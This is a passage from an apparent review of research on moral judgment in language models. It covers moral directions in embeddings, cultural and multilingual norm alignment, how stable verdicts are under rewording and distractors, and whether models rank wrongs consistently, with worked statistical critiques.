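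The papers conflict over what the directions mean. Yu and colleagues take theirs as support for the theory that morality consists of several distinct concerns. But Liga and colleagues found that adding the difference between moral and other phrases to the hidden state made models call more things moral, while lowering evaluations of every kind. The direction changed what the models treated the phrase as being about, but did not affect moral verdicts in particular. Yu and colleagues' results may have a similar explanation, because steering a model towards suffering could make it rate statements about care more highly without changing which acts it judges wrong. Testing how their steering affects verdicts on matched moral and non-moral acts would help to settle this.

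### How to test the 2021 direction

Schramowski and colleagues' method finds the line along which 64 verbs differ most. Most of those verbs were clearly positive or clearly negative, and both kinds can raise moral questions. In the example above, they would therefore differ mainly in the first number, and the method would find a line from bad to good. The ten questions used with each verb also mixed standards, since one was about whether an action is polite. Liga and colleagues' results make a general good–bad direction even more likely, although they come from GPT-type models rather than Sentence-BERT.

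Such a direction can differ from one for pleasantness. *Value Entanglement* (2026) examined models whose ratings of grammar or economic value are mixed up with the moral value of what they are rating. Across 30 combinations of model and sentence set, these ratings had an average correlation of 0.48 with morality and 0.28 with pleasantness. Pleasantness may explain some of the confusion in some models, but it does not explain it in general. The paper also notes that morality and pleasantness are hard to separate because moral scenarios are rarely emotionally neutral.

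A good test would need actions for which morality and pleasantness come apart. Giving evidence against a friend who robbed someone is unpleasant but right, spending stolen money on a holiday is pleasant but wrong, and breaking a leg is unpleasant without being wrong at all. People would rate each item for moral approval (M), pleasantness (P) and approval by other standards such as manners and prudence (N). One could then fit

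$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_M M + \beta_P P + \beta_N N$$

to the scores that the 2021 direction gives. If it is a moral direction, only β_M should be clearly above zero. If it measures good and bad in general, β_N should be as well, and if it measures pleasantness, β_P should account for most of the fit.

A simpler test needs no new ratings. Someone could build a direction from Liga and colleagues' 107 pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence, none of which the raters considered mainly moral, and use it to score the actions in Schramowski and colleagues' survey. If this direction matched the students' answers almost as well as the original did, there would be little reason to call the original moral. Its scores would still match people's opinions, but no one could tell from a low score whether the action was wrong, rude or merely unwise.

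## Whose norms come out, and whether they survive rewording

Schramowski and colleagues' moral direction gives each action a single score, which does not show whose norms the score reflects. Other researchers have since asked models about particular countries, tested them in other languages, and asked the same moral question in many forms.

### Norms by country

*Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023) tested models trained mostly on English text against two international surveys. In the World Values Survey, people in 55 countries rated how justifiable 19 things are, including divorce, abortion and political violence. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, people in 40 countries judged eight such topics.

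For GPT-2 and GPT-3, the researchers wrote sentences of the form "In [country] getting a divorce is right" and paired each with its opposite. They used five pairs of moral words and averaged

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \log \frac{P_i^{+}}{P_i^{-}}$$

where P_i⁺ and P_i⁻ are the probabilities that the model gives to the last token of the approving and the disapproving sentence.

Without country names, GPT-3's scores correlated at 0.85 with the answers of the English-speaking online participants in Schramowski and colleagues' survey. With country names, the correlation was 0.41 for the World Values Survey and 0.50 for the Pew survey. With multiple-choice questions, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.66. Ramezani and Xu conclude that the models reflect the norms of English speakers better than those of other countries. The topics probably account for part of the difference, because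 Schramowski and colleagues' survey included acts like killing people, which almost everyone condemns.

Even the lower figures may overstate what the models know about particular countries. Each correlation covers every combination of topic and country, so a model can do well just by knowing which topics people disapprove of everywhere. Here is an invented example with two topics and two countries:

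| | Violence, country A | Violence, country B | Divorce, country A | Divorce, country B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Model | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

This model ignores the country, yet its scores have a correlation of 0.87 with people's answers.

The models matched survey answers better for rich Western countries than for other countries. GPT-3 overstated how acceptable people outside the rich West find political violence and wife-beating, and understated how acceptable people in the rich West find homosexuality and divorce. Ramezani and Xu point out that much English text about other countries may come from outsiders. If so, a model asked about Nigeria could reproduce what Americans think Nigerians believe.

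Further training on the survey answers raised GPT-2's correlation with the World Values Survey from 0.23 to 0.76 for countries left out of the training. But it had trained on the same topics in other countries, so it could have learned how people in general rate a topic such as divorce. For topics left out of the training, the correlation rose only from 0.29 to 0.51. The training also lowered GPT-2's correlation with the English-speaking participants from 0.80 to about 0.71, a side effect much like those of model editing.

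### Norms by language

Another way to look for a culture's norms is to query a model in that culture's language. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) translated the verbs and questions used to find the 2021 moral direction into Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese. They applied the method to XLM-R, a multilingual model, and to a separate model for each language.

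XLM-R's German and English scores had a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.89 between the separate German and English models. Its Chinese and English scores also agreed slightly more than those of the separate models (0.94 compared with 0.91), which may mean that English influences the other languages. But its Czech and Arabic scores agreed less (0.78 compared with 0.89), so training one model on many languages does not always make the norms more alike. The researchers concluded that differences between languages in the models do not necessarily match differences between people. They had no survey answers from Arabic or Czech speakers for this part of the work, so they could not tell whether an unusual Arabic score reflected Arabic speakers' norms or poor training data.

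In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) put 237 cloze queries based on the World Values Survey to mT5, a multilingual version of T5, in 13 languages. Its answers correlated poorly with those of people in the corresponding countries. The researchers then trained the smallest mT5 model on 2,000 more sentences from Wikipedia, news articles, the Bible or the Quran, which changed between 7% and 43% of its answers. Training in Farsi, Korean, Hindi and Russian tended to change answers to the same questions, and only 14% of the changes were specific to one training language. The model had probably scored its original answers only slightly above the alternatives, so almost any training could change them. This explanation is more likely than the model having picked up Korean or Russian values.

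### What newer models have in common

Results for newer models are mixed. In work by Kwok and colleagues, models failed to reproduce cultural diversity even when told to answer as different people, but Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-4o agreed well with people across cultures. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) cite both studies in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. The 2026 comparison covering 90 societies found that models underestimate how much everyday norms vary.

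A model's moral judgments seem to depend little on where its developer is based, at least in English. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested three American models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5) on 100 moral questions. With thinking off or at its lowest setting, all five gave the same verdict on 79 of them. However, Madur wrote all the questions, partly from well-known examples in Western philosophy. The models' training data probably includes a lot of writing about these examples, and the Chinese and American models may agree because they were trained on the same English discussions.

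### Which changes should matter

Some changes to a moral question should change the answer and others should not. Julia Haas, Bridgers and colleagues build on this in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They distinguish moral performance, giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, giving them because of the considerations that matter. A model could give acceptable answers just by imitating moral reasoning it has read.

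They propose varying both relevant and irrelevant details of the same case, according to the UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site. For example, a lie to one's spouse is easier to excuse if it hides a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. A test needs both kinds of change because consistency alone is no better evidence of stored norms than it is of stored facts.

The same distinction helps in judging whether a model has stored a norm. If its verdict on a lie changes with the day of the week, it had no settled verdict on that case, but it may be applying a norm correctly if the verdict changes when it learns that the lie was about a surprise party.

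### The same quarrel told differently

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested irrelevant changes on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each post, four models had to blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or give no verdict. Another model then edited the posts in three ways. It made surface edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather. It added persuasive remarks, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". It also retold the story in the third person or in a more neutral first person. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed.

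| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Persuasive remark | 12.1 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| Retelling | 17.2 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 24.3 |
| No edit: three runs not unanimous | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 8.3 |

Because 7.5% is close to the 8.3% in the last row, van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of surface edits as noise. But the last row overstates the noise. Suppose a model chooses between two verdicts and departs from its usual one with probability p. The chance that three runs are not unanimous is

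$$1 - p^3 - (1-p)^3 = 3p(1-p)$$

If a single run departs from the usual verdict 10% of the time, three runs disagree 27% of the time. GPT-4.1's verdicts changed in 7.3% of cases after surface edits, more than even the inflated figure of 3.9%, so the edits probably have a small effect of their own.

Retelling has a much larger effect, only partly because it changes the viewpoint. The original posts were in the first person, yet the neutral first-person version changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. The neutral version replaced the forum's own expressions with phrases like "Am I at fault?". Those expressions may lead a model to judge like the forum's members, who usually side with the narrator. If so, some verdicts changed because the model switched from one group's norms to another's.

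Verdicts also changed with the format of the question. The researchers asked for the verdict before the explanation, asked for the explanation first, or put the instructions in a separate field that developers use for general instructions. Verdicts agreed across these formats only 67.6% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with those in the table, because the researchers used equal numbers of cases for each of the four main verdicts. The full set has a much smaller share of cases in which no one is at fault, and those verdicts change most easily.

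When the models received a story with no instructions, they blamed the narrator in 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% when asked for a verdict first. They gave no clear verdict in 21% of the cases without instructions. A person might do much the same, since people who hear about a friend's quarrel often offer comfort or advice and assign blame only when asked.

Models look much more consistent in Madur's test, which included ten pairs of questions with the same meaning but different wording. Every model gave matching yes-or-no verdicts on nine or ten of the pairs, with thinking on or off. But ten pairs are too few to show that newer models have overcome the problem. A model that changed its verdict on 26% of such pairs would have about a 5% chance of matching on all ten, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. A model also has fewer ways to change its verdict when it chooses between yes and no than when it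 chooses among five verdicts.

A model with stable norms could still give unstable verdicts on a quarrel. The verdict may depend on weighing several norms, such as honesty against a partner's freedom to decide for herself, and a model could hold both firmly without a fixed way to balance them. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's test, verdicts changed most in cases where the model had already varied between identical runs. In one such case, which people would probably disagree about too, a man questioned his anxious girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed no one at first, but three blamed him once he added "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

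### Whether wrongs form a ranking

A model that weighs moral concerns consistently should be able to rank wrongs. If it judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C, a property called transitivity. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested this with one-sentence scenes of seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, judged which of two scenes was worse. The scenes came in six sets, ranging from severe to mild, with 21 pairs in each. Each model was tested on every set in two orders of presentation, for a total of 60 tests across the five models.

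With P_xy as the probability that a model calls x worse than y, a set passes if there is a ranking such that

$$P_{xy} \ge 0.5 \quad \text{whenever } x \text{ ranks above } y$$

The models passed 36 of the 60 tests. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.9, the models passed eight, and six of those passes were by GPT-5.2.

Wasson and colleagues consider this a poor result, but it is far better than chance. If a model decided each of the 21 pairs by tossing a coin, its choices would form a ranking with a probability of only

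$$\frac{7!}{2^{21}} \approx 0.24\%$$

So the choices were systematic, though the pattern was not necessarily moral. A model that always picked the first option would also produce a perfect ranking if the seven kinds of wrong always came in the same order.

Reversing the options is therefore a better test, and it changed the models' rankings in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes may be minor, since swapping two neighbouring options is enough to count. But in one of Grok's sets, physical harm moved from the worst wrong to the second least bad. The scenes were the same, so there was no moral reason for the rankings to change, although people's moral judgments can also depend on the order of the options.

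When the researchers averaged each model's choices over all 12 tests, four of the five models ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad, as most people in an earlier study had. DeepSeek's ranking was almost the same as GPT-5.2's. Wasson and colleagues call this agreement an artifact, because most of these models' average rankings matched none of their rankings on individual tests. Averaging over both orders is still a reasonable way to cancel a preference for the first option, and it may reveal a real tendency. That tendency may have little to do with a ranking of values, because human raters had judged the scenes of physical harm more severe than those of disloyalty in every set.

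### Details that sway people too

A person who would not smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. They changed each dilemma by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the people affected close to the decision-maker. Most of these changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

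A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of similar size. People shifted most in response to the involvement of family or friends (12.2 points), followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and stated benefits (8.3). Most models reacted most strongly to stated benefits. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift on the same dilemmas as people did.

These shifts are poor evidence that models lack stable norms, since a sensible person may think that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers. But people don't always change their judgments for sensible reasons. A vivid description of screams adds emotion without changing what is at stake, so a model that reacts to it as people do may have copied a human weakness.

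In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed a short, unrelated text before each moral question, describing something such as a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. On questions with an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts lowered the probability that the three-billion-weight Llama 3.2 would choose the right action by an average of 30 percentage points. Neutral texts caused most of this drop too, so the unpleasantness accounted for at most nine of those points.

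In Gemma 3 with four billion weights, unpleasant text raised the probability of calling everyday actions wrong by 48 percentage points compared with no text and by 53 compared with neutral text, so the unpleasantness itself had an effect. Many of these situations were not close calls, unlike the caffeine case, so the results are better evidence that some models lack firm moral verdicts. However, three of the four models in the main experiments were small. Some experiments have reported similar effects in people, such as the smell of cinnamon rolls making them more helpful, but critics dispute those findings.

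### New meanings in nearly the same words

A model's ratings can also stay too similar when a small change in wording changes the meaning. In 2023 Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's and found a correlation of 0.95. Schröder and colleagues suspected that the model was responding to familiar wording. They changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by altering a few words, or even a single letter. They asked 374 Americans and four models to rate the original or changed versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The table gives average ratings before and after the change for some of the actions, with their wording slightly shortened.

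| Original action | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | rightfully convicted | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Taking a shortcut on a marathon course in order to win | running on the course | −2.5 → 1.2 | −3.8 → −3.9 |

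The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios. On the changed scenarios, the correlations were 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.64 for Llama 3.1 and 0.61 for Centaur, a version of Llama trained on answers from psychology experiments.

The high correlations are less impressive than they look because people rated every original action as either clearly good or clearly bad. Their published average ratings imply that a program that only sorted the 30 actions into good and bad would also reach 0.99. After the changes, people rated many actions closer to the middle, so sorting was no longer enough.

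This also means the fall in the correlations exaggerates how much worse the models became, so the average change in rating is a fairer measure. People's ratings changed by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur.

GPT-4o-mini's rating hardly moved for "rightfully convicted", which is ordinary English. The failure resembles BERT's completion of "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". Some of the other changed scenarios are bizarre, such as closing a lift door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in, and the models may have read the odd words as mistakes, although the instructions told both people and models that they were not.

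GPT-4o-mini may well have stored the norm that innocent people should go free, but it also approved of freeing guilty prisoners. The four models are now old, and Madur's test does not show whether newer ones do better, because both versions of each pair had the same meaning.
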